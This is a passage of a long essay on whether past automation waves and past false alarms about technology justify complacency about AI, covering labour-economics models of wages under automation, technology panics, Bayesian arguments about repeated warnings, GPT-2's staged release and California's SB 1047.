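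The table gives the record for each quantity. The last column lists what could be different after a crash in AI.

| Quantity | Reset in past cycles? | What happened | What could differ now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuations | Yes | Railway shares fell 64% and the Nasdaq 78%; Symbolics went bankrupt | Large technology companies have other income |
| Funding | Yes, then it returned | New railway capital nearly stopped; governments cut AI budgets in both winters | Private companies supply most of the money |
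| Public interest | Yes | Most railway papers closed within a year; some researchers avoided the name "AI" | Many more people already use the technology |
| Computing power | No | Chips improved through both winters | Growth depends heavily on AI spending, and servers age quickly |
| Published methods | No | Backpropagation remained available after the crash of 1987 | Companies publish less of what they know |

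## Jobs after two centuries of automation

When a boom collapses, investors lose money, but machines continue to do the tasks they have taken over. Nobody returned to spinning cotton by hand when British railway shares crashed in the 1840s. Yet employment has recovered from every wave of automation so far, and people who expected machines to end the need for human work have been wrong for more than two hundred years. How much that should reassure workers today depends on what restored employment each time, and on whether each recovery used up something the next one will need.

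### Two hundred years of false alarms

The reassuring argument consists of four claims: people have often warned that machines would end work, work did not run out, a known mechanism replaced the work that was lost, and that mechanism still operates.

People have warned since at least the 1770s that machines would take away work. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) quotes Thomas Mortimer, who wrote in 1772 that he never wished to see a saw mill, because it would take work from thousands of people. The Luddites broke textile machines in England between 1811 and 1816. In 1821 the economist David Ricardo reversed his earlier view and wrote that replacing workers with machinery often does them great harm. In 1935 Ewan Clague, who later ran the US government's labour statistics, expected machines to displace workers faster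 than the economy could reabsorb them. President Lyndon Johnson set up a commission on automation in 1964. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader's prediction that within thirty years 2 percent of the world's workforce could produce everything people wanted. Another wave of warnings came in the 2010s, when Frey and Osborne estimated that machines could take over up to 47 percent of American jobs.

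These warnings are not seven separate trials. Mokyr and colleagues argue that many Luddites were angrier about low wages and working practices than about machines. Clague was writing in the middle of the Great Depression, when weak demand was a more likely cause of unemployment than machines. Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do and did not forecast unemployment. The prediction Rifkin cited is a clearer failure, since its thirty years ended in 2025.

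The claim that work did not run out is also well supported. In *False Alarmism*, Atkinson and Wu (2017) used US census data from 1850 to 2015 to measure how fast the mix of occupations changed. For each decade, they added the jobs gained in growing occupations to the jobs lost in shrinking ones, then divided the total by employment at the start of the decade. This measure peaked at over 50 percent between 1850 and 1870 and was only about 10 percent from 2000 to 2015. Their employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, campaigns for faster innovation, but the census figures do not support the view that technology was upending the labour market by 2015.

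In the industrial economies, the number of jobs kept up with the number of people, but the hours in each job fell by about half. The average worker put in about 2,950 hours in 1870 and about 1,500 in 1998. As people became richer, they took some of the gain as free time, so the fall isn't evidence that employers had run out of work for them. But because each job now involved fewer hours, a count of jobs overstates how fully the old demand for labour came back.

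### How the work came back

Suppose a household spends £10 a year on cloth, and a new loom cuts the price of the same cloth to £4. The household can spend the £6 it saves on other things, which creates work for the people who make them. Atkinson and Wu consider this the main way the economy replaces lost jobs. They judged whether technology had caused each occupation's growth or decline, and found that in every decade technology directly created fewer jobs than it eliminated. Even in the relatively good years from 2010 to 2015, it created about six jobs for every ten it eliminated. Higher spending made up the difference, mostly by adding jobs in existing occupations such as nursing.

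Mokyr and colleagues put more weight on new kinds of work. Early nineteenth-century machines could replace only a few human activities, and they created jobs for mechanics to repair them, supervisors to run the factories and accountants to manage the larger firms. Inventors also created new kinds of products. A weaver's children could become telegraph operators, an occupation that economists two generations earlier could not have predicted.

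*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by linking eight decades of new job titles to US census records. The best-known result is that only 40 percent of workers are in occupations that existed in 1940, which the investment firm Apollo charted from the paper's data in *60% of today’s workers are employed in occupations that didn’t exist* (2024).

The change was large but slow. The share of workers in the old occupations fell from 100 to 40 percent between 1940 and 2018, a decline of about 1.2 percent a year. Old jobs often disappeared slowly too. Otis developed the self-service lift in the 1920s, yet the number of American lift operators reached 114,473 in 1950, and the occupation lasted until about 1990. The record shows that new work can replace old work at this pace, but it includes no case in which machines took over most tasks within a decade or two.

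Atkinson and Wu see no reason for the mechanism to stop, because people still want far more than they have. But unsatisfied wants create jobs only if people are needed to satisfy them. If machines could make everything the household bought with its spare £6, the extra spending would pay for more machines.

Mokyr and colleagues recognise this difficulty. The machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced strength and dexterity, but they could not read, compare, reason or make quick decisions. AI and robots may do all of these, so the historians call it "frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different, though they add that people have often thought so before.

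### What the first recovery cost

Industrialisation turned out better for the British economy than for the people who lived through it. Mokyr and colleagues cite Charles Feinstein's estimate that British wages hardly rose before 1815 and were less than 30 percent higher in the mid-1850s than in the 1780s, an increase of under 0.4 percent a year. Historians dispute when living standards improved, but by many estimates, workers waited longer than a working lifetime for their wages to reflect the new productivity. Some also had to work longer hours in more dangerous places to earn the increase.

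Some groups did much worse than the average. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, collect three cases that historians have recently measured:

- **Hand spinning** employed up to 10 percent of the British population in 1770. Machines eliminated it, few new jobs replaced it, and the loss was still visible in the 1830s.
- **Bootmaking** in nineteenth-century Britain lost about 150,000 jobs to machines and gained about 142,000 new ones, but the people who lost the old jobs did not move into the new ones.
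- **Telephone operators** in the United States left the workforce or took lower-paid jobs when automatic switching replaced them in the early twentieth century.

An economist who looked only at total employment in bootmaking would see a fall of 8,000 jobs and conclude that almost nothing had happened.

Whether the past supports a forecast about jobs therefore depends on the outcome being forecast. The industrial revolution did not cause permanent mass unemployment, but two generations of workers gained little from it. Schneider and Vipond also argue that it may be the only past change comparable to AI in scale. If so, the reference class has one member, and most of the reassuring cases since then are too small to count.

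### Tasks as a stock that could run out

In 1983 Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, gave the best-known version of the opposing argument. He expected people to lose their place as the most important factor of production, as farm horses had lost theirs to the tractor. Like people, horses had kept finding new work for generations while engines improved, until engines could do nearly everything horses were useful for.

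The argument treats employment as the wrong quantity to watch, because employment recovers after each wave of automation while the list of things machines can do keeps growing. If the list of things people can do is finite, each recovery moves workers into a smaller set of tasks that machines cannot yet do.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, turn this into a mathematical model. They divide all work into very small tasks, such as adding two numbers or reading the expression on a student's face. They order the tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the amount of computation a machine needs to do each one. At any moment, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. That level rises exponentially as computing improves.

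Production needs all the tasks, and extra output of one is a poor replacement for another. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, L the number of workers, and K the stock of machines, measured by the number of workers they could replace. Workers earn more than the machines that could replace them as long as

K ÷ L > Φ ÷ (1 − Φ).

With ten machines per worker, this holds until machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or 91 percent. Past that threshold, the tasks only humans can do are too few to employ every worker. Some workers have to do tasks that machines also do, and competition lowers every wage to what it costs to use a machine for the same work.

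Wages begin to fall well before that point. If more of one task can make up only moderately for less of another (an elasticity of one half), and the number of machines stays at ten per worker, the model gives

wage = [(1 − Φ) ÷ (Φ² ÷ 10 + (1 − Φ)²)]²,

where 1 is the wage in an economy without automation. When machines can do half the tasks, the wage is 3.3. It peaks at 4.7 when they can do 70 percent and is back to 1 at 91 percent, although total output has grown elevenfold.

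In this model, automation raises wages by letting plentiful machines do more tasks, which makes the scarce human contribution more valuable. It also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks. The first effect is stronger early on, and the second later. In one of the paper's examples, where tasks are even harder to substitute for one another, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and then drop by about 85 percent.

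### The race with capital

Investment can postpone the threshold, because more machines per worker make labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Whether wages can keep rising depends on how many very complex tasks there are.

In one case, complexity has no upper limit and the tail of very hard tasks is thick, meaning that many tasks lie far beyond what machines can do at any given time. The share of tasks left to people then shrinks slowly. With the parameters they use for illustration, their formulas give the following long-run results:

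| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None: wages fall to what a machine earns |

The first row resembles the past century in rich countries. Up to the third row, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Beyond that row, investment can't keep up with automation, and faster automation hurts workers.

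In the other case, complexity has an upper limit. Korinek and Suh argue that the tasks people perform cannot be infinitely complex because the human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. Machines then automate the last task at some date, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three.

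A wage collapse could be temporary, in which case the economy would cross a threshold but not a tipping point. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse within a few years, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once investors have built enough machines to make human labour scarce again.

Even an endless supply of hard tasks may not protect wages. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, and give it a tenth of all income, wages in their otherwise favourable scenario peak after about ten years. After 25 years workers earn no more than machines, because the fixed resource limits investment.

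### Why the early years look alike

A small calculation shows how hard it is to tell the two cases apart from past wages. Imagine two economies that both start without automation and have ten machines per worker throughout. In the first, the tasks are finite, and machines take over 1 percent of the original number every year, so that none are left after a century. In the second, machines take over 1 percent of the tasks that are still left, so the tasks never run out. The wage formula above gives these results:

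| Year | Tasks left to people, finite | Tasks left to people, endless | Wage, finite | Wage, endless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 70% | 74% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 50% | 61% | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 70 | 30% | 49% | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 90 | 10% | 40% | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 1.0 | 4.4 |

For seventy years, wages in the economy that is running out of human tasks are at least as high as in the second economy. A historian who had watched them more than quadruple would have no reason to expect an imminent collapse, so decades of rising pay are weak evidence that the supply of human tasks is endless. Wages in the second economy would also peak, at about year 120, if the number of machines were fixed, so continued growth there also depends on investment.

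The tasks left to people would distinguish the two economies sooner than wages would, but nobody can count them directly. Autor and colleagues criticise earlier research for treating human tasks as a fixed set, since new tasks have appeared throughout history. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine old tasks. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, defines a goal, drafts text, reads the result and decides whether to try again, and people did all of this long before AI.

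Both claims can be true. Autor and colleagues count occupations and job titles, while Korinek and Suh are concerned with the abilities that those jobs use. Past machines lacked most human abilities, so people got the new jobs. But if a new job needs only old abilities, a machine that has those abilities can do it as soon as the job exists. The finding that sixty percent of workers are in new occupations is therefore good evidence that people invent new work, but poor evidence about who would do that work if machines had every ability it required.

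### Wages when machines can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts where Korinek and Suh's bounded case ends. He assumes that machines can do all useful work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for output to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. For supplementary work, he suggests the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

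In his model, machines eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. Either way, nobody earns more than it would cost to run the computers that could replace them. Wages stay above zero because computing power always has other uses, but they stop rising with the size of the economy.

Labour's share of all income therefore shrinks towards zero. Its upper limit is

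H ÷ (Q + H),

where H is the computing power needed to replicate all human work and Q is the total computing power of the economy's machines. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for one brain and 10²¹ for all computers today. Eight billion people at the lower figure make H about 80,000 times Q, so this limit is nowhere near binding yet. Total computing power would have to grow about eight million times before the limit fell to 1 percent. That would take 46 years if it doubled every two years, and 59 years with the higher figure for the brain. It would happen sooner if software came to need less computation than a brain does for the same work.

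Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group earn more than before AGI. Suppose a representative 1 percent of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as they did before. They would produce what they used to earn. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them into it would raise total output, which can't happen in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. So they must earn at least that much outside. The proof fails if they also need land or energy, because they would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

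This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two results use different starting points. The comparison economy in Restrepo's proof has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall from their peak to the level of an economy where machines do nothing, which is 1 in the table above. Workers can be better off than they would be without machines and still lose more than three quarters of their peak wages.

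Whether wages fall along the way depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task only when it becomes worth the cost, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but the software isn't good enough, each software advance can displace workers at once, and people who lose the last task that only they could do take an immediate pay cut.

### Comparative advantage, human service and horses

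A comparative advantage can be worth too little to live on, which weakens the common reply that people will always have one in something. The farm horse in the earlier example had a comparative advantage in ploughing, but the farmer kept it only until the tractor time it freed was worth less than its upkeep. Similarly, if a person's day of work frees a tenth of a machine's day, that work is worth $50 when machine time costs $500 a day, but only 50 cents when machine time costs $5 a day.

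Comparative advantage guarantees that people can do something useful, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. Restrepo adds that people cannot count on keeping even one essential task to themselves. If machines multiplied the output of every other task while a fixed number of people did that one, it would limit the growth of the whole economy, so that task would be worth automating too.

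The reply that people will want to be served by people is harder to dismiss. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society chooses to reserve for humans, such as those of judges and priests. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. Suppose labour receives 66 percent of income today, as in their simulations, and its share falls to 10 percent, all of it for services that people want only from other people. If output grew tenfold meanwhile, total wages would rise from 66 to 100 percent of today's income.

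Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers would survive. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. Few would, but patients go to a doctor for a result. People who go to a chess tournament or a football match pay to watch other people compete, which better machines don't provide. Programs overtook the best human chess players decades ago, and people still follow human tournaments. This demand protects some jobs, but nobody knows how much of their income people would spend on such services.

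People also differ from horses in several ways that weaken the comparison. They can learn thousands of jobs, while a horse could do only a handful, which should delay the threshold but would not necessarily remove it. People also own property and vote, so they could receive income from the machines as shareholders or through taxes and public payments. Korinek and Suh calculate that slowing automation could substantially raise wages while reducing output. These differences give people ways to protect their incomes, but employers may still stop needing their labour.

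### Has the restoring mechanism weakened?

If automation used up tasks faster than people created new ones, labour's position should worsen from one decade to the next. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) tried to measure both effects in the United States. They could not count tasks directly, so they tracked the share of each industry's income that went to workers. They set aside the changes in that share that wages and the cost of capital could explain, then counted any remaining fall in an industry as displacement by machines and any remaining rise as new tasks for people.

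| Average change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages per person | +2.5% | +1.33% |
| Effect of higher productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Effect of displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Effect of new tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Displacement and new tasks combined | −0.01% | −0.35% |

In the first forty years, new tasks almost exactly offset displacement. By this measure, the record was very close to a repeated cycle, in which machines took over many tasks and labour's position returned to where it started. In the next thirty years the losses accumulated, and by 2017 they had reduced the demand for labour by about 10 percent. In manufacturing, displacement alone reduced it by about 30 percent.

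An earlier transition went better for workers. American farms mechanised quickly between 1850 and 1870, and labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 percent. But workers moved into industry, where labour's share was higher and rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent in 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo find no comparable source of new work after 1987.

Autor and colleagues find that inventions that automate work have reduced demand for labour more in the last four decades than before, while inventions that assist workers have not increased it more than before. They also found, according to SciTechDaily, that new work used to include many middle-class factory and office jobs but now tends to be either highly paid professional work or low-paid service work.

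This is the best evidence that something has changed, but it falls well short of showing that tasks are running out. About two thirds of the deterioration came from faster displacement and one third from slower creation of new tasks. New tasks still offset half of the displacement. Weaker productivity growth accounts for nearly three quarters of the slowdown in wages. That doesn't fit with machines becoming powerful enough to replace everyone, since such machines should raise productivity quickly.

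The method could also misclassify other changes as automation. If employers gained bargaining power or raised their profit margins, labour's share would fall even if no machine took over a task, and Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge this problem. They think it more likely that incentives changed than that people ran short of ideas for new labour-intensive work. American tax law subsidises equipment and taxes employment, and large technology companies have concentrated on removing people from production. Governments could reverse those incentives, but could do little if the stock of tasks were fixed.

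### Employment in 2026

These figures end in 2017, before companies began using chatbots and AI agents. The most discussed research since then concerns young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, the August 2026 update of a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

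The history of the horse is one reason to take that gap seriously, because breeding collapsed while most of the horses were still on farms. Employers can likewise stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss experienced staff, so a decline in a type of work may appear first among the young. But employers also hire fewer beginners when borrowing is expensive or after recently hiring too many people, and technology companies, which have many exposed jobs, hired heavily during the pandemic.

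Other findings from 2026 suggest that AI has not yet replaced much labour. The first half of the Stanford title reports no widespread displacement. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same US Census question. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

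AI should have affected software more than any other field by now. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. MIT Sloan describes the work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Steps slower than writing code now limit how much software reaches users. If people still do those steps, their work should become more valuable for a while, as in the first half of Korinek and Suh's model.

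The gap among young workers and the stability of the rest of the labour market do not show whether human tasks are finite. Exposed workers also lost out in past waves of automation, and total employment recovered. But even an economy with finite human tasks would have high employment and rising wages for most of its history. Stronger evidence that tasks are finite would be a period of fast productivity growth in which labour's share of income fell and workers who lost their jobs to AI found that AI could also do the new jobs. In past waves, only people could do most of the new jobs.

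## Repeated false alarms about dangerous technology

People have long feared that new technology would end work, harm children's health or corrupt morals, and more recently that it would threaten human survival. Many of the older fears look silly in hindsight, and people often dismiss warnings about AI for that reason. Whether it is a good reason depends on why the earlier warnings failed and whether the danger grows between warnings.

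### The cycle of technology panics

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, treats Preston's study as one episode in a long series. Critics feared reading addiction when novels became popular in the eighteenth century. Comic books and television caused alarm in the mid-twentieth century, followed by video games and social media.

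Amy Orben, a psychologist, divides each panic into four stages:

1. **Panic creation.** A new technology takes up more of children's time, and people blame it for a social problem that already worries them.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians win attention by opposing the technology, then leave scientists to find the answer.
3. **Wheel reinvention.** Researchers start again with the crudest question, whether the technology harms children in general, because they have no theory that carries over from the last one.
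4. **No progress, new panic.** Results come too slowly to guide policy, and public attention moves to a newer technology.

Orben explains why panics recur and why research fails to settle them, but she doesn't show that every worry was false. She writes that in all of her cases the public moved on without being calmed by evidence. A panic that ends this way is a poor example of a false alarm, because nobody has established that the predicted harm failed to occur. Research published in 1961 did find that television didn't make children more aggressive, but a US task force later blamed it for violence anyway. Orben also writes that it is "just a matter of time" before someone invents a truly harmful technology.

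Her history also contains both kinds of record. Public concern resets with each new device, but the hours children spend on media do not. Children reported about 10 hours a week in 1934. Fifty years later, television alone took up 14 hours and 40 minutes a week, and by 2019 British children spent 20.5 hours a week online. These surveys are only roughly comparable, but if any harm came from the total hours, perhaps because children slept less, then radio, television and social media would be steps in one process rather than three separate trials.

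The cycle shows that panic is weak evidence of danger, though it isn't evidence of safety either. Suppose people panic about 90 percent of harmless new technologies and 95 percent of harmful ones. Someone who thought a technology had a 10 percent chance of being harmful, and then learned that people were panicking about it, should raise the estimate only to 10.5 percent.

### The coffee argument

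Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote an essay about an argument he kept encountering, that AI will be fine because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be fine. He replies that other worries came true, and that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol until both had hurt many people. Anyone drawing a general lesson from false alarms has to show that they are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander doubts that anyone has done this and suspects that it may be impossible.

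How the speaker found the example also matters. Someone who goes looking for a false alarm will find one whether false alarms make up 90 percent of past worries or 10 percent, so the example is no evidence about the proportion. A worry picked at random would be weak evidence. A person who already knew of 50 false alarms and 50 real dangers would, by Laplace's rule, put the chance that the next worry is false at 50 percent. One more false alarm would raise that to 50.5 percent.

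Alexander finds the same fault in an argument from his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about advanced AI, has pointed out that Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. One mistaken denial proves no more than one false alarm does. Coffee is also a doubtful example of a false alarm, because kings feared that coffee houses would foster revolution, and people who met in them did help to organise revolutions.

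### A rising dose

A long series of failed warnings about one technology looks like better evidence, especially when the same people gave them all. Alexander discusses this case in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024).

A patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that nobody knows whether 100 milligrams is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning at 250 milligrams and at 500, and each time the patient is unharmed. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor never predicted that any particular dose would kill. The patient treated the doses as repeated trials, but each was larger than the last, so surviving 500 milligrams did not establish that 1,000 was safe.

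Alexander puts numbers on a similar dispute over whether giving Ukraine each new type of weapon might provoke Russia into using a nuclear one. He compares two theories that start out equally likely, one in which each new type carries a 2 percent chance of a nuclear response and one in which the chance is zero. The probability that three new types provoke no nuclear response is 0.98³, or 94 percent, under the first theory and 100 percent under the second. After three types with no such response, the probability of the first theory therefore falls from 50 percent to 48.5 percent, and that of the second rises to 51.5 percent.

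The calculation shows that a few quiet steps are only weak evidence against a modest warning. It uses the same 2 percent at every step, as it would for a die, so it does not show the danger rising. The chance of disaster at the fourth step is 2 percent of 48.5 percent, or 0.97 percent, slightly lower than the 1 percent at the start.

To match the doctor's case, the chance of disaster has to grow with each weapon. Suppose the first theory instead gives chances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 percent for four successive weapons. After three weapons without a disaster, belief in the theory has fallen only slightly, to 48.2 percent. But the chance of disaster from the next weapon is 3.9 percent, nearly eight times the 0.5 percent for the first. Someone who looked only at the failed warnings would become a little less worried even though the risk had grown.

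### Penny Panic and the loss of trust

Alexander doesn't want to excuse every repeated warning. He gives the example of "Penny Panic", who warns before each election that a certain party will abolish elections and rule as a dictatorship if it wins. The party wins several times, and elections continue. Alexander sees no reason why the chance of dictatorship should climb with every election until it becomes certain, the way a drug's danger rises with the dose. Each term is more like another throw of a die, and earlier terms are good evidence about the next. But the risk would build up if every government weakened the courts a little and nobody repaired them.

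How quickly listeners should lose trust in Penny depends on how confident she was. The table starts from even odds between a warner and someone who thinks the danger is zero, and shows how much belief in the warner remains.

| Warner's chance of disaster at each step | After 1 quiet step | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45.0% |
| 20% | 44.4% | 33.9% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0.1% |
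| 90% | 9.1% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, a listener should lose trust faster in someone who gave it a high probability than in someone who gave it a low one. After a confident warning fails, the listener should return to their earlier estimate but not go below it, because the failure is not evidence that the danger is smaller than they first thought. In one of Alexander's examples, a listener thinks the chance of dictatorship in each term is 0.00001 percent, hears Penny say 90 percent, and gives both views equal weight, which makes 45 percent. Three safe elections bring the estimate down to 0.09 percent, and more would bring it close to the original figure.

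### Why good warnings often prove wrong

Katja Grace, who writes about AI on her blog World Spirit Sock Puppet, goes further and argues that an honest lookout ought to raise many false alarms. The boy in the fable was wrong to lie about the wolf. But if a wolf attack does a hundred times as much harm as an alarm, preventing one attack is worth as many as 99 false alarms. The lookout should then shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1 percent, and most of the shouts will be false even if the lookout estimates every probability correctly.

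This makes bad lookouts hard to identify, since they can claim that each of their alarms was also a long shot. Grace proposes collecting people's warnings and scoring them as a set. Suppose a lookout puts the chance of a wolf at 5 percent every time. If that figure is right and the occasions are independent, ten alarms in a row will all be false 60 percent of the time, so ten false alarms are weak evidence against it. A hundred in a row would all be false only 0.6 percent of the time, so after that many the village should stop believing the 5 percent figure.

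Grace's ratio also depends on who has to respond. If an attack would be only ten times as bad for the neighbours as running up the hill, they should stay at home unless at least one alarm in ten is real, even though the shepherd is right to keep shouting. The same is true of warnings about technology. Testing a product may cost little compared with the harm it could do, but banning it also means giving up its benefits, a loss that Orben says advocates of precaution often leave out.

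Some warnings don't come true because people act on them. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people remember the episode as a panic. Any count of false alarms will include some averted disasters, and it's hard to say how many.

### When to give up on a warning

Readers of Alexander's essay objected that his argument could protect any warning from refutation. Whatever dose the patient survives, the doctor can say that the next one might be fatal. One reader asked how large a dose the patient would have to survive, and how many times, before the doctor should admit being wrong. Orben describes a similar defence in debates about children and media, where sceptics routinely hear that the true effects will appear only over a longer period.

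In the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answered with the example of Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader. One hypothesis is that Castro is mortal and has the normal chance of dying at each age, and the other is that he is immortal. Someone who predicts his death every year will be wrong for decades. If he reaches 90, or even 110, the probability that he is immortal barely rises, because it started tiny and some mortals live that long. If he reaches 150, there is reason to reconsider whether he is mortal.

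Another reader gave the example of someone who is 99 percent sure that an event will happen on one of the next thousand days, each equally likely. After one day without the event, that confidence should barely change, but after 990 such days it should fall to about even odds. The same formula applies to Falk and colleagues' empty drawers.

Evidence can therefore count against a warning that gives a probability and a range. If a doctor says that the fatal dose is almost certainly below two grams, and the patient survives two grams, the doctor has to back down. A warning with no range can't be refuted, but it gives the patient very little reason to expect harm from the next dose in particular. Belief in even the modest 2 percent warning in Alexander's example falls below 10 percent after 109 quiet steps.

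For AI this answer is only partly satisfactory. Actuaries know how long people live, but nobody knows at what level of ability AI systems become dangerous. As one participant in the discussion noted, it isn't clear whether to measure the steps in time, computing power or training data. Davidson's forecasts had the same problem. Two careful people could disagree for years about when the record without a disaster had become long enough.

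### Whether there is a threshold at all

The argument also works only if there is a threshold. Alexander points out that Castro had to die some day and that even water is toxic in a large enough quantity. He thinks AI has a threshold too, since it would be surprising if AI systems in the year 2500 still could not hack important computers or help terrorists.

That argument establishes very little, though it is persuasive. Drinking enough water is fatal, but nobody warns against drinking a glass of it. The doctor's warning is useful only if the fatal dose could plausibly lie between the last dose and the next. Any estimate should also leave some probability that no dose within reach will do harm, just as the shelf may have no limit.

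A more capable attacker may also face more capable defenders. One reader suggested that enough defenders with AI systems trained on 10²⁶ operations could stop an attacker whose system was trained on 10²⁷, provided they had practised against each other first. The danger would then depend on the gap between attack and defence. Another reader replied that the defenders would include rival states and unreliable machines, which might not work together. This disagreement matters, but the years without a disaster so far do little to settle it, because they fit both a steady gap and a slowly widening one.

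### Warners with something to gain

Some people sound the alarm because it benefits them. Orben notes that politicians gain publicity from technology panics and that researchers gain funding. When AI companies warn about their own products, they may invite regulation, but they also advertise how powerful those products are.

A warning is less informative when the speaker has a motive to give it. If someone would raise the alarm whether or not the danger was real, the alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the listener should ignore it, but the danger itself is unchanged. Alexander illustrates this with repeated claims that an elderly president had dementia. Political opponents made the claim at every election, so Alexander learned almost nothing from it. But he puts the chance of developing dementia at that age at about 4 percent a year, so someone who had not considered the question for two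 years should have put the chance at roughly 8 percent, regardless of the opponents' claims.

The people who dismiss a danger may have motives too, so comparing motives rarely settles whether the danger is real. Evidence that does not depend on trusting the warner, such as a test that outsiders can run, is more useful.

### GPT-2 and the release that came in stages

People who accuse AI researchers of crying wolf often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and at first declined to release in full. Documents from that year record a prediction, a precaution and several measurements, but in the popular version, OpenAI called the model too dangerous to release and then nothing happened.

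- **The prediction.** OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed ways in which people could misuse such systems: misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. The list contained no catastrophe.
- **The precaution.** OpenAI published a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and kept back the one with 1.5 billion. It called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.
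- **The measurements.** Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI gave the small final increase as one reason for releasing the largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output, which it considered too low to rely on alone.

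*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release of GPT-2, mentions "minimal evidence of misuse so far". That was mildly reassuring about the smaller versions, which anyone could download, but much weaker evidence about the full model, which OpenAI withheld for most of the nine-month process. The company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

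OpenAI released the model in stages and checked for harm after each one, the way the doctor in Alexander's story would have wanted to increase a dose. Critics can reasonably say that the precaution was unnecessary, since the full model came out and no disaster followed. But in August 2019 OpenAI wrote that the issues with large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time".

### Limits on computing power

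Alexander's own AI example is SB 1047, a California bill from 2024. In his account, sceptics complained that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10²³ operations, then about 10²⁴, and now wanted a law covering anything above 10²⁵.

Alexander's figure for the bill's compute limit is ten times too low. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. A lower limit of 3 × 10²⁵ applies only to developers who adapt a model that is already covered. An analysis for the California Assembly gives the same main limit, and the law firm Foley (2024) notes that it matched one in an executive order by President Biden. The mistake doesn't damage Alexander's argument, but it makes the limit seem much closer to the models of the time than it was, since developers need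 about 20 months at the recent pace to increase training compute tenfold. The bill's supporters wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that covered models would be substantially more powerful than any in existence.

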